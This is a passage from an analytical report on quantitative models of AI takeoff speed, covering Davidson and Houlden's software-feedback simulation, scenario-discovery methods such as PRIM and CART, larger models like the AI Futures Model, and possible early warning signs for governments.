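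The parameter *r*, the returns to software R&D, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden started with data on computer vision, where *r* was about 1.4. They doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen by 2030. Without the increase for improvements after training, the same steps would end at about 0.8, which is too low for progress to speed up.

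Davidson and Houlden split the distance to the limits into two parts. They guess that training could become 100 to 1 million times more efficient before it matched human learning, and 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient after that. Together, these are 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as one year of progress. They call this input a massive remaining uncertainty.

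The last input, *p*, measures how much extra parallel work helps. If research labour suddenly doubled, the pace of progress would rise by a factor of 2^*p*. At the median of 0.3, that is a 23% increase.

### How the simulation moves forward

The model comes from a standard theory of economic growth in which new ideas get harder to find. Let *S* be the level of software, λ the penalty for researchers duplicating each other's work, α the importance of labour relative to computing power, and β the rate at which improvements get harder to find. With computing power constant and research labour proportional to *S*:

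growth rate of software ∝ *S*^(λα − β)

Doubling *S* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β), and it multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden define *p* as λα and *r* as λα/β, which turns the rule into:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

If *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is 0.3, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last if *r* is 1.5, and about 5% more if *r* is 0.8. The first doubling takes three months divided by *f*, because Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. If *f* is 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days.

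They also subtract a fixed amount from *r* after each doubling, chosen so that *r* reaches zero when software reaches its limit. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson described the whole model as "literally four lines of code". At each step, software doubles, time advances by the current doubling time, the rule sets the next doubling time, and *r* falls.

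Davidson and Houlden drew random values for the four inputs, ran the simulation many times, and reported how often a given amount of AI progress fitted into a short period:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They warn that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, so the main result is about a 60% chance of three years of progress within one year. This result held up in two variants, staying at 57% when they allowed for the time needed to retrain each new AI system and rising to 59% when automation arrived gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress within one was less stable, reaching 32% in the gradual version, which also used higher values for *r* and the distance to the limits.

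### Labelling a run as fast

The published percentages show how often progress is fast, but not which inputs make it fast. To find those inputs, the analyst first has to label each run by whether it meets the criterion "three years of progress in one year".

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 24 doublings. In this example, a run is therefore *fast* if software doubles at least 24 times in the first 12 months.

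The threshold depends on the units used to count doublings. The simulation measures software by how much research labour it is worth. A doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings in those units, because it gives researchers smarter AI as well as more copies. Davidson and Houlden put the doubling time of training efficiency at six months, so six years contain 12 doublings of training efficiency, or 24 doublings in the simulation's units. Three years of progress is also a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings, but an analyst who set the threshold at ten would label many more runs as fast. With *r* at 1, an initial speed-up of 2.5 would be enough instead of 6.

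The label is stricter than the published measure in one respect, because Davidson and Houlden count any one-year period, not only the first. A run with *r* at 1.5, *f* at 2.5, and the other inputs at their medians makes about 15 doublings in its first year, so it is not fast under this label. But starting about 14 months in, it makes 24 doublings in under ten months, so it counts towards the published 57%. The first-year label suits someone who wants to know how much time there would be to react after full automation.

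### The boundary between fast and slow

Two simplifications make the fast region easy to calculate: *p* stays at 0.3, and software has no limit, so *r* never falls. Only *f* and *r* then vary. Let *q* be the factor 2^(0.3(1/*r* − 1)) that links one doubling time to the next. The time for 24 doublings, in months, is:

(3/*f*) × (1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*²³) = (3/*f*) × (1 − *q*²⁴) / (1 − *q*)

Setting this to 12 months gives the smallest *f* that makes a run fast:

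*f* needed = (1 − *q*²⁴) / (4 × (1 − *q*))

With *r* at 1.5, *q* is 0.933 and *q*²⁴ is 0.189, so *f* has to be at least 0.811/0.268, or about 3.0. When *r* is 1, all 24 terms in the sum equal 1, so *f* has to be at least 24/4, or 6.

| *r* | *f* needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 (above the sampled range) |
| 0.8 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 (below the sampled range) |

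With *r* on the horizontal axis and *f* on the vertical axis, the boundary falls steeply and then flattens. No run is fast when *r* is below about 0.64, and every run is fast when *r* is above about 2.6. Between those values, a higher value of one input can make up for a lower value of the other.

If runs are spread evenly across the ranges of both inputs on logarithmic scales, about 59% of them are fast. This base rate comes from dividing the space into thin vertical strips and adding up the fast part of each. In the strip at *r* = 1, for example, runs are fast when *f* is between 6 and 32, which covers 60% of its logarithmic range.

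The result is close to the published 57% partly by luck, because removing the limit adds fast runs while counting only the first year removes some. With no limit and *r* above 1, doublings keep getting shorter, so every run eventually has a year with 24 doublings. Counting any one-year period would therefore raise the share to 65%.

### Comparing boxes with the true region

The next table scores seven boxes against this region. All the figures are hand calculations of areas, not output from PRIM or CART.

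| Box | Mass | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* ≥ 1 | 58% | 88% | 89% |
| *f* ≥ 6 | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| *r* ≥ 1 and *f* ≥ 6 | 35% | 60% | 100% |
| *r* ≥ 1.2 and *f* ≥ 4.15 | 37% | 62% | 100% |
| *r* ≥ 0.8 and *f* ≥ 4 | 51% | 82% | 94% |
| *r* ≥ 0.9 and *f* ≥ 3 | 54% | 85% | 94% |
| *r* ≥ 0.9 and *f* ≥ 4 | 47% | 78% | 97% |

The single condition on *r* does much better than the single condition on *f*, although both boxes contain about the same share of runs. Since 59% of all runs are fast, the *r* box's density of 89% is an improvement of 30 percentage points, while the *f* box's density of 70% is an improvement of only 11.

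The box with *r* ≥ 1 and *f* ≥ 6 contains no slow runs, but it leaves out 40% of the fast ones. These limits seem natural because progress starts to accelerate at *r* = 1, and the speed-up needed at that point is 6. Moving the box's corner along the boundary to *r* = 1.2 and *f* = 4.15 keeps the density at 100% and raises coverage slightly, to close to the maximum for any box without slow runs.

No box can do much better on both measures, because the boundary is curved and a box has a square corner. Widening the box to include more fast runs also adds slow ones near that corner. For example, the box with *r* ≥ 0.9 and *f* ≥ 3 includes a run with *r* = 1 and *f* = 4, which takes 18 months to double 24 times.

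A single condition that combines the inputs, *f* × *r*² ≥ 7, works better here. It would have about 98% coverage and 94% density, but squaring *r* has no obvious meaning. For most audiences, "*r* is at least 1" is probably the most useful description, provided its false positive and false negative rates are reported with it.

### Where PRIM and CART would tend to go

With a peel fraction of 0.1, the slice with the lowest *r* at PRIM's first peel contains no fast runs, while about a quarter of the runs in the slice with the lowest *f* are fast. PRIM would therefore raise the lower limit on *r*. If the runs filled the space evenly, it would do so three times in a row, moving the limit to about 0.73, raising density from 59% to 80%, and keeping 99% of the fast runs.

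At the fourth peel the two candidates are almost tied, with 34% fast runs in the lowest-*r* slice and 35% in the lowest-*f* slice. In a real ensemble, which one PRIM removes could depend on chance. PRIM would then trim both inputs, pass close to the box with *r* ≥ 0.9 and *f* ≥ 3, and move towards a smaller box with only fast runs. On the resulting trade-off curve, the first few boxes would restrict only *r* and the later ones would restrict both inputs.

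CART would also split on *r* first. A cut near 0.9 lowers the Gini impurity from 0.48 to about 0.22, while cutting *f* at 4 or 6 lowers it only to 0.45. On the high-*r* side, the best next cut is at an *f* of about 4, and one of the two resulting leaves is the last box in the table. In the other leaf, with *r* ≥ 0.9 and *f* < 4, 56% of runs are fast, so CART would label it fast too. Merging the two leaves gives "*r* ≥ 0.9", with 93% coverage and 87% density.

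Neither algorithm would put a limit at exactly 1, because the share of fast runs doesn't change abruptly when *r* passes 1. An analyst who sees a limit of 0.9 might round it to 1 because 1 has a meaning in the theory. Rounding lowers coverage by about five points and could lead readers to confuse "fast" with "accelerating".

### Accelerating is not the same as fast

About 12% of fast runs have *r* below 1, and about 11% of runs with *r* above 1 are slow. For example, a run with *r* at 0.9 and *f* at 16 slows down with every doubling but starts so quickly that it completes 24 doublings in about six months. When *r* is 1.2 and *f* is 3, the run takes almost 17 months to complete 24 doublings, even though it speeds up with each one.

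*Speed-up calculator* looks at the case where automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate. Unlike the simulation, the calculator lets computing power keep growing. When *r* is below 1, the boost from the feedback loop is proportional to 1/(1 − *r*), so raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the boost two and a half times as large, even though progress doesn't accelerate at either value. With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress was 3.3 times as fast as today, or about 13 doublings a year. That would be a large change to live through, but it is well short of 24 doublings a year.

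Suppose an analyst had instead labelled runs as cases of interest whenever progress accelerated. With no limit on software, the box "*r* > 1" would then score 100% on both coverage and density, because the model defines acceleration as *r* > 1. The box would only restate the label, so the analyst would learn nothing from it about the speed of progress.

The input *p* also has different effects on the two sides of 1. A higher *p* makes acceleration stronger when *r* is above 1 and deceleration stronger when it is below:

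| *f* needed for a fast run | *p* = 0.15 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 25.4 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

If *p* also varied, these effects would partly cancel across the whole ensemble, so an early slice or split on *p* would gain little. PRIM could still find a lower limit on *p* after removing most of the low-*r* runs, but not if the analyst had already dropped *p* because it seemed to have little effect overall.

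### Sampling *r* on a linear scale

Davidson and Houlden set the bounds for *r* at a third of the median and three times the median, which suits a logarithmic scale. Sampling uniformly on that scale gives an *r* of at least 1 in 58% of runs. Sampling uniformly on a linear scale with the same bounds raises that share to 81% (2.6/3.2) and the median from 1.2 to 2.0.

| | *r* on a logarithmic scale | *r* on a linear scale |
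|---|---|---|
| Runs with *r* ≥ 1 | 58% | 81% |
| Base rate of fast runs | 59% | 80% |
| Coverage of "*r* ≥ 1" | 88% | 95% |
| Density of "*r* ≥ 1" | 89% | 93% |
| Density of "*f* ≥ 6" | 70% | 88% |

The change comes entirely from how the analyst distributed the other input, so someone who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that a speed-up of 6 nearly guarantees a fast takeoff. The box "*r* ≥ 1" scores higher on both measures in the second column but is less informative, because its density is only 1.2 times the base rate instead of 1.5.

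The scale matters more here than in an ensemble meant only for exploring a model, because Davidson and Houlden interpret their distributions as probabilities. Their 57% depends on both the logarithmic scale and the bounds. The *f* needed at each value of *r* doesn't depend on either, so it is safer to quote to people who disagree about how likely high values are.

### Putting the limit back

The nearest limit in the sampled range is six years of AI progress away, which equals 12 years of software progress, or 48 doublings. If *r* starts at 1.2, it has to fall by 1.2/48, or 0.025, at each doubling to reach zero at the limit. It therefore reaches 1 after only eight doublings, and progress slows from then on. The median distance of 11 years allows 88 doublings, and *r* reaches 1 after about 15.

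Applying the update rule step by step, with *p* still at 0.3, shows how much the limit moves the boundary:

| Starting *r* | *f* needed, no limit | *f* needed, limit 11 years away | *f* needed, limit 6 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.6 | 17.9 | 33.4 (above the sampled range) |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| 1.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The limit matters a lot when *r* starts at or below 1 and hardly at all when *r* starts at 2. With a high starting value, *r* stays above 1 for most of the 24 doublings even when the limit is near, and the early doublings are so quick that the later slowdown adds little time. In the full model, a search for fast runs would probably still restrict *r* first. A condition on distance to the limit would help mainly near the boundary, so it could easily disappear when the analyst resamples the runs.

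These figures rely on *r* falling by the same amount at every doubling. Davidson and Houlden say this could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before software nears its limit, or they might hold steady until it is almost there. In the second case, the no-limit column would apply even to the nearest limit, because 24 doublings are only half of the 48 available.

Distance matters much more if the label requires ten years of progress within one year instead of three. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson reran the simulation after raising the upper estimate for improvement beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose from roughly 15% to about 25%.

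A run can't make ten years of progress if the limit is only eight years away, so every run that meets the ten-year label has a distance of at least ten. That condition holds in 60% of the sampled range and covers all the cases of interest, but with a base rate of 18% its density is only about 30%. A search on the ten-year label would therefore probably restrict distance early and then restrict *r* and *f*, even though distance barely mattered for the three-year label in the same simulation runs.

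## Larger takeoff models and the limits of what a box shows

The takeoff model in the previous section has so few inputs that an analyst can calculate its fast region from a formula. Larger takeoff models have dozens of inputs that interact over simulated years, and nobody can see from their equations which combinations produce a fast takeoff. PRIM and CART could be more useful for these models, but any box they found would also depend on more assumptions.

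### Three larger models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) divides AI software and hardware research into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. Automation speeds up research, which makes software more efficient and so raises effective compute further. Two important inputs are the effective compute at which AI can do every task and the gap between that level and the level at which it can do 20% of them. The model measures takeoff as the time taken to cross that gap. With Davidson's original settings, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, arrived in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected, and updated inputs moved the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

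GATE, from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a similar approach but also models how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. An analyst could measure takeoff in GATE by how quickly the automated share of tasks rises or how quickly economic output grows.

Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo built the third model, the AI Futures Model, and released it in December 2025. It follows AI through three main milestones:

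- An **automated coder** can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** also matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and selecting and interpreting experiments.
- A **superintelligence** outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, by twice the margin that separates them from a typical professional.

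The natural measure of takeoff is the time from automated coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's December 2025 parameter values, this time was under one year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production.

### What the published sensitivity analyses leave out

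Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website for the Full Takeoff Model. The site summarises 10,000 sampled combinations of inputs, does the same under a more aggressive assumption about the compute that full automation requires, and ranks the parameters by importance. Epoch AI calls the ranking "superficial". The developers of the AI Futures Model also published a basic sensitivity analysis, and the five main sliders on their website control the most influential parameters. The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends heavily on the *research taste slope*, which sets how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

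These rankings show which inputs matter, but not which ranges of several inputs together produce a fast takeoff. A smaller model shows why this gap matters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters with eight. METR, which evaluates AI systems, built the model to forecast when AI will do 99% of AI research, not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. The analysis fixes one parameter at a time, samples the others, and plots the median date.

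The two parameters that moved the date most were the slowness of automation and β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find. METR samples slowness between 1.5 and 4.2. At 3.6, effective compute has to grow 37-fold to raise the automated share of research from 50% to 73%. The median date passes 2036 only when slowness exceeds 3.6, and setting β to 0.9 gives a date of 2034. METR concludes that dates after 2036 would need both slow automation and a high β.

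That conclusion has the form of a box with two conditions, but the plots don't quite establish it. If the median date at a slowness of 3.6 is 2036 when β is free to vary, about half of the runs at that value finish after 2036. Slow automation alone may therefore be enough in many runs. A search of the same ensemble would settle this by comparing coverage and density with and without the condition on β.

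METR's ensemble would be poorly suited to that search because it draws each parameter from a triangular distribution, which puts few runs near the ends of the range. If the distributions peak in the middle, only about 40 of 10,000 runs have slowness above 3.6 and β above 0.9. Spreading the runs evenly would give about 320.

The AI Futures Model's developers did publish one joint result, based on the simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027. In 35% of those runs, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than 0.7 times as long as the last, compared with 17% of all runs. So early automation and fast takeoff tend to occur together in the model. The result still gives no input ranges, and it partly reflects correlations that the developers built into the sampling.

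### The state of exploratory modelling in AI governance

As of early December 2026, no published study appeared to have applied PRIM or CART to any of these models, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. A project proposal posted on a forum in 2026 gives some evidence from inside the field. Its author had seen many probabilistic forecasts and strategic scenario exercises, but no computational exploratory modelling. The author wants to build a simulation for AI governance think tanks with the EMA Workbench and use PRIM to isolate the scenarios in which a policy fails. The proposal is mainly about geopolitical shocks, such as a blockade of Taiwan, so even this project would not search a takeoff model.

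Groups in this field usually write scenarios in the older way, starting from themes. CFG, a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team first identified 25 parameters through foresight experience and rounds of structured deliberation. Even with two settings each, 25 parameters have more than 33 million combinations, so a team working by discussion has to choose a handful without knowing what the rest would produce.

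The gap may exist because takeoff modellers mostly want dates and probabilities, which a Monte Carlo analysis already provides. But the runs in that analysis are also an ensemble, so anyone with the inputs and outputs of the 10,000 Full Takeoff Model samples could label and search them without running the model again.

### A study someone could run

The AI Futures Model is the best candidate, because its takeoff measure is explicit and its developers keep revising it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published new parameter values and changed part of the model. An analyst could start from that version, or a later one, and vary eight inputs:

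| Input | Suggested range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste slope | 1 to 6 | The three forecasters' medians are 2.3, 2.7 and 3 |
| Value of a top researcher's experiments relative to a median researcher's | 2 to 8 | Their medians are 4 to 4.35 |
| Speed-up that AI gives to coding today | 1.04 to 4 | Lowest and highest estimates in the August update |
| Time for that speed-up, minus one, to double | 2 to 10 months | Company surveys imply about 2, and Kokotajlo's median is 5 |
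| How far labour can replace compute (ρ) | −1 to 0 | The original median is −0.15, and its plausible range includes 0 |
| Growth of compute | 1.25 to 2.6 times a year | METR's assumptions from 2026 to 2058 |
| Time to train each new model | 0 to 6 months | Zero removes the delay from retraining |
| Rate at which ideas get harder to find | Half to double the default | No agreed bounds |

The ranges are deliberately wide, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and repeat the search. A logarithmic scale suits most of the ranges. The analyst should sample the inputs independently, without the model's built-in correlations, so that PRIM can separate their effects. Varying the training time may require changes to the code.

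The study needs two labels for fast takeoff, one for runs that reach superintelligence within one year of the automated coder and one for runs that reach it within three. Fast takeoff could have different causes under each label. Compute has little time to grow in one year, so the one-year label may depend mostly on research taste, while growth in compute could matter more over three years. Some runs will not produce an automated coder before the simulation ends. Counting those as slow would lead the search to conditions for early automation, so the analyst should exclude them and report how many there were.

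Ten thousand runs are ample for eight inputs by the rule of thumb that relates runs to inputs, but varying all 33 parameters would take about 650,000 runs even at the lower minimum. The model's website originally took roughly a second to update, which suggests that 10,000 runs would take a few hours. A coarse first pass over all the parameters would show whether the shortlist omits an important one.

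The analyst would then apply PRIM and CART to each label and check the results with new simulation runs, resampling and added noise inputs. A box would be worth reporting if it still performed well on the new runs and did clearly better than the simplest rule anyone could read from the equations.

### When a box restates the equations

The simplest rule is often a threshold at which growth starts to accelerate. In Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the equation for software *A* is:

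d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + β(*r* − 1))

*A* reaches infinity in finite time, which the paper calls an explosion, exactly when *r* is above 1. Li and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds when improvements arrive at random times. A search for runs that explode would only return this threshold, as with acceleration in the Forethought model.

The AI Futures Model has a similar threshold, but it combines three inputs: the research taste slope, the advantage of top researchers over median ones, and the rate at which research turns into better software. Together they determine whether improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, which the developers call a *taste-only singularity*. In the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of Lifland's simulations the doublings get quicker.

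The identity density × mass = coverage × base rate gives upper bounds on how well this threshold can predict a fast takeoff, before anyone runs a search. The condition "taste-only singularity" has a mass of 38%, and only 26% of runs take less than a year, so its density on the one-year label can't exceed 26/38, or 68%. On the three-year label, where the base rate is 43%, its coverage can't exceed 38/43, or 88%. So at least 31% of the runs with a taste-only singularity take more than a year, and at least 11% of the three-year takeoffs happen without one. Other inputs must account for the difference, and a search could find them.

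Li and colleagues also found that crossing the threshold does not guarantee a fast explosion. They took a published 90% interval for *r*, from 0.73 to 2.09, fitted a distribution to it, and fixed the initial pace of progress at a doubling every 4.5 months. Among the cases with *r* above 1, the median time to an explosion was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years.

The taste-only threshold depends on three inputs at once, so PRIM would need the combined quantity as a new column, and the resulting box might only restate the equation. A useful test of the box is whether the model's developers learn something from it that they could not have written down beforehand, such as how much faster compute has to grow to make up for a low research taste slope.

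### Ranges that go out of date

Most of the ranges are educated guesses, and forecasters revise them often. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported the first changes in April, three months after the model's release. One was to the doubling time of METR's *time horizon*, which measures AI systems by the length of the coding tasks they can complete. The median estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, citing the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

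In August the AI Futures Project, which developed the model, gave most weight to a different source of evidence, the speed-up that AI gives to coding. On 10 November it published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An analyst who had set narrow ranges around the December 2025 medians would by then have been searching the wrong range of values.

New evidence about a parameter's likely value affects a box less than a forecast. Suppose the search finds that takeoff takes less than a year when the research taste slope is above 2.5 and compute at least doubles every year. In August, Lifland raised the median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. The box would not change, but readers would see that the best estimate had moved closer to the 2.5 threshold. The search can find that threshold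 only if it lies inside the sampled range, which is the main reason to sample widely.

A change to the equations is more serious. The August version simulates the training run a company needs before it can use its software improvements, and this made takeoff somewhat slower. Any box from the December version would describe a model its developers no longer use. The analyst should publish the version and code with the box so that others can rerun the search after each update.

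### Structure as an input

Some disagreements are about the form of the equations rather than the values in them. One of the most important is how far research labour can replace compute. AI companies need both, since researchers test ideas by running experiments. A standard formula combines them, shown here with equal weights:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the *Cobb-Douglas* form that METR uses, in which enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below 0, compute becomes a bottleneck. The table shows how many times research output grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed:

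| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 13 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 102 | 2.0 |

METR argues that the choice between the first two columns hardly affects its forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period it covers. The first row supports this. The choice matters much more in a takeoff, where AI labour could grow thousands of times faster than compute.

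Delay is another structural choice. Li and colleagues consider what happens if each improvement takes a fixed time *D* to deploy, so that today's research depends on the AI of *D* months ago. With *B* standing for *A*^β, their equation becomes:

d*B*/d*t* = *C* × *B*(*t* − *D*)^*r*

During the first *D* months, growth depends only on levels of software that existed at the start. Those levels are finite, so software is still finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to the next *D* months and to every period after it. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents an explosion at every value of *r*.

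*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating progress as a series of separate steps. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many trips around the feedback loop fit into that time, so the time for each trip, which Ord calls the *generation time*, has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the sum to be finite. Halving each time is enough, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

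A model without an explosion can still have a very fast takeoff. Li and colleagues illustrate their equations with an *r* of 1.386 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. Without a delay, software becomes 1,000 times better in 15.5 months and reaches infinity about a month later. Solving the delayed equation with the same settings and a three-month delay gives about 33 months for the thousandfold gain. The delay therefore changes this run from fast to slow if "fast" means a thousandfold gain within two years, but not if it means within three. Finite labels like these avoid the question of infinity, which nobody expects a real system to reach, but they can still depend on the delay.

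The best way to handle such choices is to include them in the ensemble. Two of them fit on a continuous scale, since a ρ of 0 gives the Cobb-Douglas form and a training time of 0 removes the delay. Others need a switch. For example, the August version has three ways to estimate when an automated coder arrives, based on time horizon, coding speed-up or revenue, and the analyst could assign a third of the runs to each. Splitting on a switch separates a large share of the runs at once, so CART or a lenient PRIM rule would suit these choices.

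If the first split in the tree is on a structural choice, two groups of experts could agree on every number and still expect different takeoffs. That would be a good reason to study the structure before refining the other estimates. If structural choices never appear in the boxes, the conditions that do appear are safer to report.

This approach covers only structures that someone has written down. None of the eight inputs represents the automation of chip production. The August version still leaves it out, though all its developers expect it to speed up takeoff. Running the same search on GATE, which includes more of the economy, would give a partial check. GATE has different inputs, so the analyst would have to compare what the boxes mean rather than their limits.

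### From mass to probability

Readers of takeoff forecasts are especially likely to mistake a box's mass for a probability, because the same models also produce probabilities. The condition "*r* above 1" holds in 58% of runs under Davidson and Houlden's range and in 74% under Li and colleagues' fitted distribution. Both groups use the same threshold and differ only in the distribution they assign to *r*.

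The analyst can use evenly spread runs to find the box, then calculate its probability under each forecaster's distributions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each publish parameter estimates, so one box would have three probabilities to compare with the threshold at which a precaution is worth taking. If those probabilities fell on both sides of the threshold, the box would show which input the forecasters most needed to discuss.

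### Conditions that could serve as warning signs

For a government or company, the most useful conditions are those that people can observe while there is still time to act. Acceleration itself is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose software improves at a rate proportional to *A*^1.2, which leads to an explosion if it continues forever. Suppose instead that it follows this rule only until software is 1,000 times better than today, and then settles into steady exponential growth. Every measurement before that point is the same in both cases. Ord's general argument is that an explosion depends on the whole future relationship between *A* and its growth rate, because the time to reach infinity is:

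time = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from today's level to infinity

Here *f*(*A*) is the rate of improvement at level *A*. Measurements over a limited range can't confirm or rule out that this integral is finite, although Ord accepts that they are some evidence. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, the level would not reach infinity in finite time, even though the growth looks explosive. The problem is smaller for labels defined by a finite level, which depend on *f* only up to that level, but people would still have to extrapolate beyond what they had measured.

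Acceleration also takes time to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The observer knows the initial rate of improvement and how sharply it would accelerate. The table uses the same *r* of 1.386:

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the explosion |
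|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer has most of a year left if progress comes in many small steps, but the warning arrives almost too late to use if it comes in a few large ones. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and an observer who had only this record and knew less about the rates would need longer. They also calculate when a 12-month response would have to start to be ready in time with 95% probability. If each improvement doubles capability, the response would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. Their example begins at 4.5 months, so even a response started on the first day would miss the 95% target.

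Inputs measurable before full automation are therefore better warning signs than acceleration. One is the speed-up from AI coding tools, but current estimates vary widely. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because of who took part, and an Anthropic staff survey in which the average estimate was 4 times. Their model extrapolates the speed-up minus one, which ranges from 0.04 to 3 across these estimates. That gap is more than six doublings, or about 31 months at Kokotajlo's median doubling time. Repeated trials with the same design would narrow the gap. Data on how much companies use AI are easier to collect but less informative. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but they note that this is not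 an estimate of effective research labour.

Research taste is also becoming measurable. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends heavily on how fast research taste improves, so repeating such tests on each new model could be more informative than another estimate of *r*.

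Generation time may be the easiest to observe, because companies already know how long their training runs take. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for pre-training and later reinforcement learning. If the proposed study found that takeoffs of less than a year almost always required training times below, say, six weeks, a regulator could watch for times that short well before takeoff began. The regulator would need to know which loop it was measuring, because an agent that rewrites the software around a fixed model can complete a loop in seconds. Ord expects the gains from this narrow loop to run out quickly.

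Other conditions would make poor warning signs even if they appeared in every box. Nobody can observe how far software is from its limits until progress slows. A company could estimate ρ at today's ratio of labour to compute by giving some research teams less compute and measuring how much their output falls. But a fast takeoff would depend on the value of ρ when AI labour has grown a thousandfold, which experiments today cannot measure.
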